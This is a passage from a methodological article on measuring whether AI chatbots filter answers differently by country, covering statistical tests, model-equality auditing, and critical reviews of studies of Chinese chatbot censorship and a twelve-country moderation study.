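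If a filter refuses every request from one place and none from another, the correction raises the number of requests needed per place only from 4 to 12. With 12 requests per place, there are 2,704,156 ways to choose which 12 of the 24 are refused. Two of these are complete splits, so a complete split has a p-value of 0.00000074, just under the threshold. Eleven requests per place would not be enough. The increase is small because each extra request per place makes the smallest possible p-value almost four times smaller. Comparing every country with a single control instead of with all the others would reduce the number of pairs from 66 to 11, but the test would still need 11 requests per place.

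Weak filters require many more requests to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the corrected threshold would take around 1,240 per question in each country, or about 15 million for the whole study.

Lipphardt and colleagues used Holm's correction for comparisons between countries. It tests the smallest p-value against the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold slightly for each larger one, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences.

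### Screening, then confirming

Testers can avoid most of these requests by working in two stages. In this example, the chatbot filters 10 of 1,000 questions in Turkey, refusing them 90% of the time there. It refuses the other questions in Turkey, and all questions in the other country, 20% of the time.

In the first stage, the testers ask each question three times per place and keep those with at least two more refusals in Turkey than in Australia. On average, this catches about 8 of the 10 filtered questions, along with 56 others that pass by chance. In the second stage, the testers send 20 new requests per place for each of these 64 questions. A filtered question might get 18 refusals in Turkey and 4 in Australia, with a p-value of about 0.00002. This is below the threshold of 0.05 ÷ 64, or about 0.0008, which is based on only the 64 questions tested in this stage.

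The two stages take about 8,600 requests, compared with 40,000 for asking every question 20 times in both countries. However, the first stage misses two filtered questions, which a looser rule or a few more requests could catch.

The second stage has to use only new answers. The 56 unfiltered questions are on the list because they happened to get more refusals in Turkey, and when the testers ask them again, their refusal rates will tend to return to 20% in both countries. If the testers added the first answers to the new ones, they would count the same chance refusals twice, once in selecting the question and again in judging it. The geoblocking study by McDonald and colleagues included its first three requests in the final count of 23, but this does little harm when a real block page appears almost every time.

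Checking the results after every few requests and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 5% also produces false discoveries, because each check is another chance for a false positive. Testers can fix the number of requests in advance or use a method that allows early stopping. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes continuous monitoring with e-values, which measure accumulated evidence. When nothing has changed, an e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the chance that a suitably built running total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the testers check.

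### Pairs, questions and topics

Comparisons between two countries should use the same questions and models in both. In the twelve-country study, eight commercial models were available in the United States but only DeepSeek's in Cuba and Iran. The average for Cuba therefore covers only DeepSeek, and comparing it with the American average for all eight models would mix the effect of the country with differences between companies.

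Comparing results question by question can make even single requests informative. Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions once in each country, and the chatbot refuses 220 only in Turkey and 150 only in Australia. The testers set aside the questions with matching results because these don't help show which country has more refusals. If location had no effect, each of the 370 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. This calculation is known as McNemar's test, and its result here is good evidence that the refusal rate across the whole set is higher in Turkey. It does not identify which questions were filtered, and most of the 220 mismatches are probably due to chance.

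A difference found on particular questions may not hold for the whole topic. Testers might send each of ten questions about the Turkish government 100 times from Turkey and 100 times from another country, and find that the chatbot refuses one question every time in Turkey and answers everything else. The difference in totals, 100 refusals in 1,000 requests against none, is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it shows only that the chatbot treats that one question differently. The other nine showed no difference, and with another ten questions the testers might have found differences on none or five.

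To make a claim about the topic, testers need a representative sample of questions, and the number of questions matters more than the number of repeats. If they use m questions and send each k times per place, the variance of the average difference between the countries is roughly

τ² ÷ m + 2p(1 − p) ÷ (m × k)

where τ (tau) measures how much the true difference varies from one question to another. Repeating the same questions reduces only the second part. With τ at 20 percentage points and p at 20%, sending 20 questions 50 times each gives a typical error of 4.8 points. Sending 200 questions 5 times each takes the same 1,000 requests per place and gives an error of 2.3 points. Testers who want to prove that one particular answer is filtered should do the opposite and concentrate their requests on it.

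### Comparing whole answers

Comparing refusal rates won't detect a filter that removes a fact but leaves a fluent answer. Other tests compare the full text of the answers. Researchers developed them to check whether companies that resell access to a model through an API provide the model they advertise.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each of a set of prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They score how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which the text matches. Their test statistic is

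average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model, answers from different groups are about as similar as answers within the same group, and the measured difference is close to zero. To judge whether a larger difference is significant, testers can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

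Comparing refusal rates is a special case of this test. If testers score each answer 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and multiply two scores to get their similarity, the statistic for one prompt is p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates in the two countries. Using the full text makes the test sensitive to many more changes, but testers can't tell from the statistic which change it has detected.

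In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model. Some were quantised, meaning stored with less numerical precision to save money, and others carried a hidden watermark in their word choices. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. They accepted two versions, stored at different precisions, as genuine and flagged a service only if it differed from both. A regional test could use two controls in different countries and flag a third country only if its answers differed from both, so that a peculiarity of one control isn't mistaken for filtering.

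The test could also detect that a company had trained a model further on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated paragraphs from Wikipedia. It might similarly detect a separate model for one country from answers to harmless questions, so testers would not have to guess which subjects the model avoids.

Newer tests need much less text. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern helps identify it. With 50 answers to each of five such prompts, the test distinguished 16 current models from one another with high reliability. The estimated cost of a 250-request audit ranged from $0.003 to $0.048 across four models.

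The same study shows that a detected difference proves little about its cause. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. After moderate changes, such as telling the model to answer directly or in lowercase, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, but the test still flagged it in up to 31% of audits after minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt. A chatbot whose system prompt contained the user's city could therefore fail this test in every country even if it filtered nothing. The researchers state that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from web search, added tools or other changes to the service.

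The most sensitive method uses prompts for which two or more first words are almost equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts that produce more than one first word at temperature zero. At these "border inputs", even a tiny change in the model can make one of the words disappear. They found that asking five prompts ten times each detected changes better than asking one prompt 50 times.

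Questions that a chatbot refuses about half the time are similar to border inputs. A regional filter would change how often the chatbot refuses them, but so would a reworded system prompt, different hardware or a small update. This is another reason to prefer questions the chatbot normally answers, since a minor change is unlikely to make the chatbot refuse them consistently.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight of them. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Testers should therefore alternate between countries throughout the test, or they could mistake a change of model for a regional difference.

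Some tests require access that users of a consumer app don't have. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) can detect a single step of further training, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to words. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) still works when a company substitutes another model for only some requests. According to *DiFR* (2025), this method compares each answer with about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, which is impossible if the owner hasn't released the model.

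A test that compares whole answers works best as a screen for regional filtering. If it finds a difference, testers can read the answers and check them against a list of facts to see what changed. If it finds no difference, and there were enough answers to give the test good power, a filter that often changes the answers to those questions is unlikely.

### When the test is a conversation

So far every request has opened a new conversation. But people often ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot reads the earlier messages before it answers. Even irrelevant text can affect the test result. When Miao and colleagues placed a long neutral passage before their simple choices, the test flagged GPT-6 Sol in every audit.

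An early refusal can make a later question look filtered. In an invented example, a chatbot has a filter for only the first of two questions, which raises that question's refusal rate from 20% in Australia to 50% in Turkey. In both countries, the chatbot refuses the second question 80% of the time if it refused the first, and 10% of the time if it answered. It therefore refuses the second question 24% of the time in Australia and 45% in Turkey, even though no filter applies to that question.

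| | Australia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| First question refused | 20% | 50% |
| Second question refused after a refusal | 80% | 80% |
| Second question refused after an answer | 10% | 10% |
| Second question refused overall | 24% | 45% |

The chatbot treats the second question identically in both countries when its first answer is the same, even though the second question appears to have its own regional filter.

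With an API, testers can avoid this by supplying the earlier conversation, including a prepared reply from the chatbot, and recording only the answer to the last message. Every request then has the same history, so the calculations for single questions apply again. In a consumer app, the chatbot generates every reply, so testers can control only the user's messages. The conversations will diverge after the first answer, even in the same country.

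The answers within a conversation influence one another, so testers using an app have to treat each conversation as one observation. Twenty conversations of five messages each are 20 observations, not 100. Testers can send the same series of messages in 20 new conversations per country and count how many contain a refusal, or how many reveal a particular fact by the end.

The script should also include follow-up questions. If a tester in Turkey asks again for a missing fact whenever an answer seems evasive, while a colleague in Australia accepts the first reply, the conversations differ because of the testers. Both should send the same follow-up every time, even when the first answer has already given the fact.

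## Filters outside the model: the study of five Chinese chatbots

A chatbot filter is most like a website block when a program outside the model does the blocking and leaves a recognisable trace. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports such filters in five Chinese chatbots. The team, mostly from the University of Michigan lab behind Censored Planet, examined the network traffic as well as the page, a practice taken from website measurement.

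Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two websites to stop offering AI services for failing to meet legal requirements. A model trained to avoid forbidden subjects sometimes answers anyway, so a company that faces penalties for a single bad answer has good reason to add a filter outside the model.

### Comparing the traffic with the screen

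The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok), Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI) and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls. They prepared each one in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent all 240 versions to every service five times. They ran these 6,000 tests from the United States with web search on.

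A program started a new chat for each question, typed the question into the service's website one character at a time, and saved what appeared on the screen. If a service rejected a question because the program had sent too many requests, the program tried again later, so rate limits did not count as censorship.

The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the website and their own browser. A chatbot's server sends an answer in small pieces as the model generates it, and the traffic record keeps pieces that later disappear from the screen. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent two complete sentences about Xi Jinping, but the screen finally showed only a warning that the output might be inappropriate.

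### Where the services block

All five services could block at the input stage, before any search or answer, and at the output stage, after the answer had begun to arrive, but the signals differed.

| Service | Input block | Output block |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A content-filter code arrives in place of an answer | The answer stops with a content-filter code |
| Kimi | Kimi's own content-filter code arrives in place of an answer | The same code interrupts the answer |
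| Qwen | The server rejects the request with a "data inspection failed" code marked "input" | The same code, marked "output", interrupts the answer |
| Doubao | A fixed apology and a pop-up suggesting another topic | The answer breaks off with the same apology and pop-up |
| Baidu-Chat | A pop-up suggesting another topic, with no search or answer | The whole answer arrives, but the page shows only the beginning |

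Some blocks happened during the web search. Baidu-Chat sometimes chose its search terms and then stopped before returning any results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also send the search results to the browser and then block the answer before its first word.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen identified their blocks explicitly, but the team had to infer Doubao's and Baidu-Chat's from several clues. Baidu-Chat's output blocks were the least certain, since a slow browser could also cut an answer short. The researchers ruled out that explanation because the same questions produced shortened answers in repeated runs.

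A test designed for websites would have missed some of these signals. DeepSeek and Kimi sent their filter codes in responses with HTTP status 200, which normally means success. DeepSeek's input block looked like an ordinary refusal on screen, and only the network traffic showed that the model had never received the question.

### An error code as a block page

OONI treats a website as confirmed blocked when its software recognises a known block page. A content-filter code can confirm filtering in a chatbot in the same way. A model may write "I can't discuss this" for many reasons, but a separate code comes from the software around the model. Company documentation confirms what two of the codes mean. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* defines its code to mean that a content filter flagged something and the service omitted content. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and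 responsible AI practices across all modalities* lists separate messages for blocked input and blocked output.

One such code confirms that a filter acted, whereas a refusal in ordinary prose remains an anomaly until testers explain it. Software can also count the codes without an AI judge, which avoids the judge's labelling errors.

American services have similar codes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists a code for responses that a fixed filter blocks because they contain prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material. It covers Google's cloud service for developers, so testers would have to check whether the consumer app's traffic includes the code too.

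The code does not show which rule was broken, because Qwen Cloud uses "data inspection failed" for anything its moderation policy forbids. Alibaba Cloud offers business customers filters with separate labels for political figures, politically sensitive individuals and several religions, among many others. Customers can switch labels on or off, except for some "red-line" ones. They select a cloud region on the settings page first, so a company could presumably apply different settings in different regions. Someone chatting with the finished product would not see the labels or the settings.

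Filters also block questions by mistake. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes 20 questions about company reports that Moonshot's own API rejected as "high risk". Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi, and six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

When the researchers sent the same 20 questions to the same model through an intermediary company, it answered all of them, so the filter depended on the access route. But in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive prompts even through an intermediary. A regional comparison therefore has to use the same route in every country, or a difference between routes could be mistaken for a difference between places.

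Testers cannot rely on these signals to last. Ablove and colleagues warn that companies may stop sending the revealing data. The services changed even during the project; Baidu-Chat, for example, began offering DeepSeek's models.

### Which blocks repeat

The number of questions blocked in at least one of the five runs varied widely between services.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) |
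|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage in one run, it did so in all five. Baidu-Chat had only one input block, but its blocks before a search worked in much the same way. Those blocks were less consistent, occurring 38 times out of a possible 50 across ten questions.

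Output blocks were much less predictable. Of the 349 questions that drew at least one, counting each service and language version separately, only 29 drew one every time. (The paper's figures for individual services add up to 32, which makes little difference.) DeepSeek blocked the output 143 times across 70 questions, or about two runs in five for each. (One sentence in the paper calls these input blocks, but its percentages fit only output blocks.)

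The difference arises because the question is the same in every run, but the model writes a new answer each time. Suppose an output filter blocks every answer that mentions a certain protest, and the model mentions the protest in 60% of its answers to a question. The filter is deterministic, but it blocks only 60% of the answers on average. The probability that it blocks all five runs is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

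The most consistent output blocks fit this explanation. An answer to "Who is the leader of China?" almost has to name Xi, and DeepSeek blocked its answer in at least four of the five runs in each language version. Baidu-Chat did the same with a question about tensions between the United States and China, where answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

Web search is another source of variation, because the services automatically determine whether to search. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek blocked 78% of questions after completing a search and 12% after skipping it. Searching may not be the cause, since DeepSeek may search more often for the kinds of question it tends to block.

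This complicates comparisons between countries. If local search results made a model mention the protest more often in one country, the same output filter would block more answers there. Traffic can help testers distinguish this from a filter that differs by country. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were, on average, almost as long as complete ones, so testers could often see whether an answer had mentioned the forbidden subject. They could then compare only the answers that did. A single worldwide filter should block the same share of those answers in every country.

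Input filters can also be inconsistent. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models played a guessing game using the opening paragraphs of up to 1,024 Wikipedia articles. Moonshot's API accepted one request twice, then rejected it ten times in a row. The researchers traced the rejections to three articles, about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. They counted a request as blocked after one rejection, but as allowed only after three acceptances in a row. Testers comparing countries should be just as wary of a single accepted request, though the game used a later model and an API rather than the Kimi website.

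Filtering also depended on the language of the question. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked one set of questions at input in both Chinese scripts and a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in Chinese. This is another reason to compare countries within one language.

### Tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

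Between 19 and 24 February 2025, before the main runs, the team tested all five services over public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It checked whether any location got a separate version of the website or a different set of blocked questions.

It found neither. The sites used the same blocking mechanisms and codes in all three places. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage in all three, and Baidu-Chat blocked 14 questions before the search in every location. The services also connected to the same companies' networks as in the main study, except that Doubao used an additional local network in Taiwan. Kimi and Baidu-Chat each connected to the same server address from all three places.

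Input blocks are so regular that even a few requests from each place could have revealed a large regional difference in the input filter. The paper does not report a comparison of output blocks between the three places, and a regional difference in those would have been harder to find because they are so irregular.

The researchers encountered these filters in the United States, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so the filters did not apply only to people connecting from mainland China. Ablove and colleagues describe this as Chinese censorship "exported abroad".

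However, the paper reports no vantage point in mainland China for the comparison, so it cannot show whether more questions are blocked there. This is worth checking because Batke and Edelson observed that a Chinese chatbot gave more censored answers on a cloud server in China.

The paper also doesn't report varying the accounts. Many Chinese chatbots require a phone number to register, and some accept only mainland ones. If a service filtered based on the account, as WeChat did, moving from Singapore to Seoul would not affect the filtering. Doubao's traffic included the user's country and IP address, so the service had the information needed to filter by region, but the tests give no evidence that it did so. A fuller comparison would send the same questions from inside and outside mainland China, using accounts registered in both places.

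### Refusals trained into the model

In 57 of the study's refusals, there was no filter signal, and the model's complete answer was a short apology. Ablove and colleagues attribute these refusals to training. Thirty-six of them were the same sentence from DeepSeek, beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Questions that drew such a refusal did so in an average of three out of five runs.

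Training can also change an answer's content. Qwen gave five answers when asked in Simplified Chinese why foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed. One described the dismissal as a normal rotation of officials, and the other four cited the official explanation and reports of an extramarital affair.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied restrictions trained into DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and running a copy on one's own computer bypasses DeepSeek's servers and any filters there. The researchers call these trained-in restrictions "local censorship", but "local" refers to one developer's model, not the user's location.

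The researchers collected questions about sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To exclude questions that any model might refuse as dangerous, they dropped those that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. This check was necessary because one of those models refused about 83% of the questions in an existing collection on Chinese politics. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left about 10,030.

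R1 openly refused 2.7% of these. It answered the other 97.3% with stock praise for China or its government that did not address the question. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first. The open refusals used the same sentence as DeepSeek's chatbot, which is evidence against Noels and colleagues' assumption that canned refusals come from filters outside the model.

The collection contains only questions that R1 censored, so the researchers generated 30 new questions in each of 96 categories to measure how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and two thirds of the questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous industrialisation campaign.

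Other models behaved differently on the original 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of them when the researchers accessed it through Microsoft's cloud. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 when they ran it locally, but its official web version was much stricter. Naseh and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra layer of censorship in the web service that outsiders cannot inspect.

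Comparing a downloaded model's answers with those on its official website can thus reveal a filter that comparing countries would miss. Outsiders cannot download models whose weights are secret, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between training and external filtering as opaque.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that filters on a company's servers affect only that company's service, while restrictions in the weights are part of every copy of the model. A downloaded R1 has the same weights in Seoul as in Nairobi and does not receive the user's IP address, so comparing its answers in the two cities would not reveal its censorship.

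A trained-in refusal could still be regional if the service gives the model the user's location. DeepSeek lets developers add a message containing the date, location, platform and language, and its documentation indicates that DeepSeek's own chatbot gives the model the same information. In principle, the company could train a model to refuse a question only when that message names a certain country. Nothing in the documentation suggests that DeepSeek has done this, but developers can test for it by changing the location in the message from Singapore to somewhere else, keeping the question, account and connection the same, and repeating the request enough times to see whether the refusal rate changes.

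## The twelve-country test of commercial models

Lipphardt and colleagues, who counted soft refusals across more than 700,000 answers, sent sensitive statements to eight commercial models from up to 12 countries each. This appears to be the largest direct test so far of whether a model's answers depend on where the user is. Location was one of their main questions, whereas the study of Chinese chatbots compared three places only as a side check. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe older products.

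### How the test worked

The countries ranged from China, which scored 9 out of 100 in Freedom House's 2024 rating of internet freedom, to Germany, which scored 77. For each country, the team used news, reports and conversations with people from there to collect statements that it expected models to refuse or dodge. Of the 1,118 statements, 550 concerned politics, 228 religion, 120 sexuality and 114 hate speech. The other 106 covered general dangers such as bomb-making. Software translated the statements into 13 languages, and 12 native speakers checked the translations.

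Seven of the study's 15 models ran only on the team's own servers, seven ran only through their companies' APIs, and DeepSeek V3 ran both ways. For the API models, the team used a VPN server in each country and sent statements in all 13 languages through every server, including Zulu through the German one. This makes it possible to separate the effect of location from the effect of language.

The team used Proton VPN servers for nine countries, ExpressVPN for Cuba and Iran, and AdGuard VPN for China, and confirmed the servers' locations with IPinfo's database. Using different VPN companies can itself create differences. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that in eight of 14 countries, the choice of VPN company significantly changed which countries' servers handled a user's web traffic.

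Some AI companies returned a message saying that they did not serve certain countries. OpenAI's API, for example, rejected requests from the Russian server. These refusals are a small positive control because they show that the VPN could change the country a company detected for the user. There was no such check for India or Brazil, where every company offered its API.

The team lacked the resources to send every statement from every place. For each set, such as the statements about German politics, it picked ten by hand to use everywhere and chose up to ten more at random. It sent each statement once in each of 13 languages, so a full set of 20 produced 260 answers per model and country. Lipphardt's (2025) dissertation, *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship*, covers the same experiment and gives percentages that fit this total. For instance, DeepSeek's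 soft-refusal rate on Indian politics from the Chinese server was 42.31%, or 110 of 260 answers.

The study's moderation rate is the share of answers that its classifiers labelled as hard or soft refusals. The soft refusal label can include open disagreement, so a moderation rate of 50% does not mean that the model withheld half of its answers.

### How much location mattered

The paper's abstract reports "relative differences up to 60% across locations", but its example compares languages, with soft refusals in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu contexts. Both rates are averaged over all locations, so they don't measure the effect of the user's country. They don't produce the 60% figure either, since the Zulu rate is 74% higher than the German rate, or equivalently, the German rate is 43% lower.

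Differences between countries were much smaller. Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues report that Russia was 2.37 standard deviations above the average. That implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 percentage points, so most countries must have been within a point or two of the average.

Other factors produced wider ranges:

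| What varied | Lowest moderation rate | Highest moderation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 22.4% (Portuguese) | 33.8% (Zulu) |
| Model | 20.6% (GPT-4.1) | 38.4% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Topic | 13.3% (religion) | 70.0% (general dangers) |

The paper says that location has a "significant impact" on moderation. In their conference slides, however, Lipphardt and colleagues say that location has a small impact, language a large one, and the content of the request and the choice of model the largest. Both descriptions can be correct, because with tens of thousands of answers even a small difference can be statistically significant.

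### Russia's three models

Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran. The paper suggests regulatory, cultural or infrastructural causes. A simpler possibility is that the Russian average covers different models.

Only Claude, DeepSeek and Grok answered from Russia. Claude had the highest moderation rate of all the models, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was unavailable there. Russia could therefore have a high average moderation rate even if every model behaved identically in every country.

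The table illustrates this with fixed rates. The paper gives the overall rates for Claude and GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek's is the sum of its hard rate (3.5%) and soft rate (26.8%). The rates marked "assumed" are invented. A tick means the model answered when asked from that country.

| Model | Rate in every country | Russia | Cuba and Iran | China | Other eight countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.4% | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
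| DeepSeek V3 | 30.3% | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Grok 2 | 30.3% (assumed) | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 28.7% each (assumed) | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 28.7% each (assumed) | – | – | – | ✓ |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.6% | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Average of available models | | 33.0% | 30.3% | 29.2% | 29.3% |

The 12 countries in this example average 29.8%, so the example reproduces both published figures, 33.0% and 29.8%, without any effect of location.

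This is an inference, not a finding of the paper, and it depends mainly on Grok's overall rate, which the paper does not give. If Grok's rate was as low as GPT-4.1's, the three models would average 29.8%, and the mix of models would explain none of Russia's excess. If it was as high as Claude's, they would average 35.7%, and Russia's actual rate would be lower than the mix alone predicts.

The results by topic are also evidence against a Russian political filter. Moderation of political statements from Russia was 15% below average, while moderation of religious ones was 5% above. A company that wanted to satisfy the Russian authorities would presumably restrict political answers first.

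Cuba and Iran, the two countries that did not differ significantly from Russia, also had no GPT or Gemini models. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the results for those two countries came only from DeepSeek, with about 6,300 answers each, and smaller samples make a difference harder to detect.

The mix of models can have a much larger effect on a single topic. DeepSeek's API had a moderation rate of 41.4% for statements about religion in China, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o mini. Averaging the models available in each country would make Cuba look far stricter than the United States on this topic, even if DeepSeek gave the same answers in both. People in Cuba would have fewer ways to get an answer, but that would be because other companies openly refuse to serve the country.

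The same problem affects the result for China, where moderation of hate speech was 54.5% above average, because only DeepSeek and the two Gemini models answered there. It is a less likely explanation for the high moderation rates for political statements from Germany (38.3% above average) and Brazil (34.1% above), because all eight models answered from both countries and from six others, including the United States. The paper doesn't report significance tests for these two results or break them down by model, so they remain unexplained.

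### German politics, asked from India

One result avoids the problem of the mix because it concerns a single model. An April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a moderation rate of over 50% for German political statements sent from India, compared with about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil had a p-value below 0.0001.

This is the study's strongest lead. A gap of at least 21 points is too large to come only from the model's random choice of words. If both countries had the same underlying rate, two sets of 260 answers (20 statements in 13 languages) would typically differ by about four points. The lack of repeated requests therefore matters less here than it would for a single question. A second run on another day would still help check that the difference lasts. Data collection took about three months, and the paper does not say whether the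 team alternated between countries.

A more serious problem is that the Indian and Brazilian servers may not have sent the same statements. Of the 56 statements about German politics, the team used ten everywhere and drew another ten at random from the other 46. Lipphardt and colleagues write that they designed the draw to use every statement equally often. That requires the draw to change between models, languages or countries, because a single draw would leave 36 statements unused. If it changed between countries, up to half of the statements sent from India differed from those sent from Brazil.

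If the ten fixed statements had the same moderation rate in both countries, the rates for the ten random statements would have to differ by 42 points to create an overall gap of 21, for example 60% in India and 18% in Brazil. That is a large difference, but ten statements are a small sample, and a model may refuse one political statement in almost every language and answer another in all of them.

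The chance of such a gap depends on how much moderation rates vary between statements. If their standard deviation were 30 points (an invented figure), two countries given ten different statements each would typically differ by about 7 points, and a gap of 21 points would occur in roughly two of every 1,000 comparisons. But Gemini answered from nine countries, which makes 36 pairs, and the study had 44 sets of statements, so there were up to 1,584 comparisons for this model alone. Two or three gaps this large could appear even if location had no effect.

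The paper presents the German result as an example from a chart of sets that showed high moderation and large differences between countries, so, like a question that passes a first screening, it needs to be confirmed with new data despite its small p-value. As the paper describes it, the test treats each answer as a separate observation, although 13 are translations of one statement. The test is good evidence that the two groups of answers differ, but the reason could be that the statements differ.

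The direction of the result is also hard to explain as a legal restriction, because a rule made for India would more naturally apply to Indian politics than to German politics. Lipphardt reports in the dissertation that moderation of German political statements was also higher from Turkey than from Germany, which is no easier to explain.

If the difference is real, it would have to come from something that responds to the IP address, such as a country-specific setting or different data centres for different regions. The paper describes changing the network connection but mentions no separate accounts for each country, so the IP address was probably the only location signal that changed. The test could have missed filters that depend on the account's country and those only in the consumer app.

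### Naming the country in the prompt

The team also tested whether telling a model the user's country changes its answers. They ran Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on their own servers and added "from a user located in" and the name of a country to the instructions. Lipphardt reports no substantial effect and concludes that the regional differences in the commercial models probably come from the companies' moderation systems rather than from training.

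That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The team did not test Qwen 2.5 from different countries, and Gemini or Claude might react differently to a country's name. A stronger test would have used DeepSeek V3, which the team had in both forms.

Qwen's soft-refusal rate for hate speech was also less "stable" than described, ranging from 51.1% to 62.2% depending on the country named. The model ran on the team's own servers, so no company's regional filter could have caused this 11-point range. Either the country's name affected the model, or the rates vary this much for other reasons, such as a different selection of statements. In both cases, a similar gap between two countries in the commercial results would not by itself show that a company filters by region, and Russia's excess over the average was only 3.2 points.

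### DeepSeek's API and the downloaded model

The team also compared DeepSeek's API with a downloaded copy of the same model. The paper's abstract and conclusion say that moderation was higher in the local copy, but its results section says the opposite. There, soft refusals made up 26.8% of answers from the API and 23.2% from the local copy, a relative difference of about 15%. Hard refusals were slightly more common in the local copy, at 4% compared with 3.5%.

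The results section is probably right. It gives the actual rates, and the paper's appendix also reports a higher moderation rate for the API than for the local copy, although it puts the API's rate at 26.3% instead of 26.8%. The difference was larger for statements about religion in China, where the API's rate was 41.4% and the local copy's was about 24%.

Even so, a higher rate from the API does not prove that DeepSeek's servers add a filter. The team kept the default settings on both sides, and these can differ, for example in how randomly the model picks its words. Repeating the test and recording DeepSeek's content-filter code could show whether the cause is a filter or a difference in settings.

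DeepSeek was the only company that served all 12 countries, so only its API results can be compared across the whole study without distortion from the mix of models. The comparison with the local copy does not test for regional differences, because that copy ran in one place and isn't tied to a country.

### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the twelve-country comparison with newer models. The Oversight Board tested more recent ones, but only from Australia. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used automated browsers set to several European countries and American locations before major elections, but it collected only 174 answers from language models and changed the browser language to match the location.

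In *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the same team addressed one limitation of its study by comparing APIs with the websites that most people use. In October 2025, it sent 100 English statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both. All the requests came from California, so this study did not test location either.

They conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive, but their evidence is mixed. Each figure in the table is the number of statements, out of 100, for which one route's answer was more restricted than the other's.

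| Who judged the answers | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

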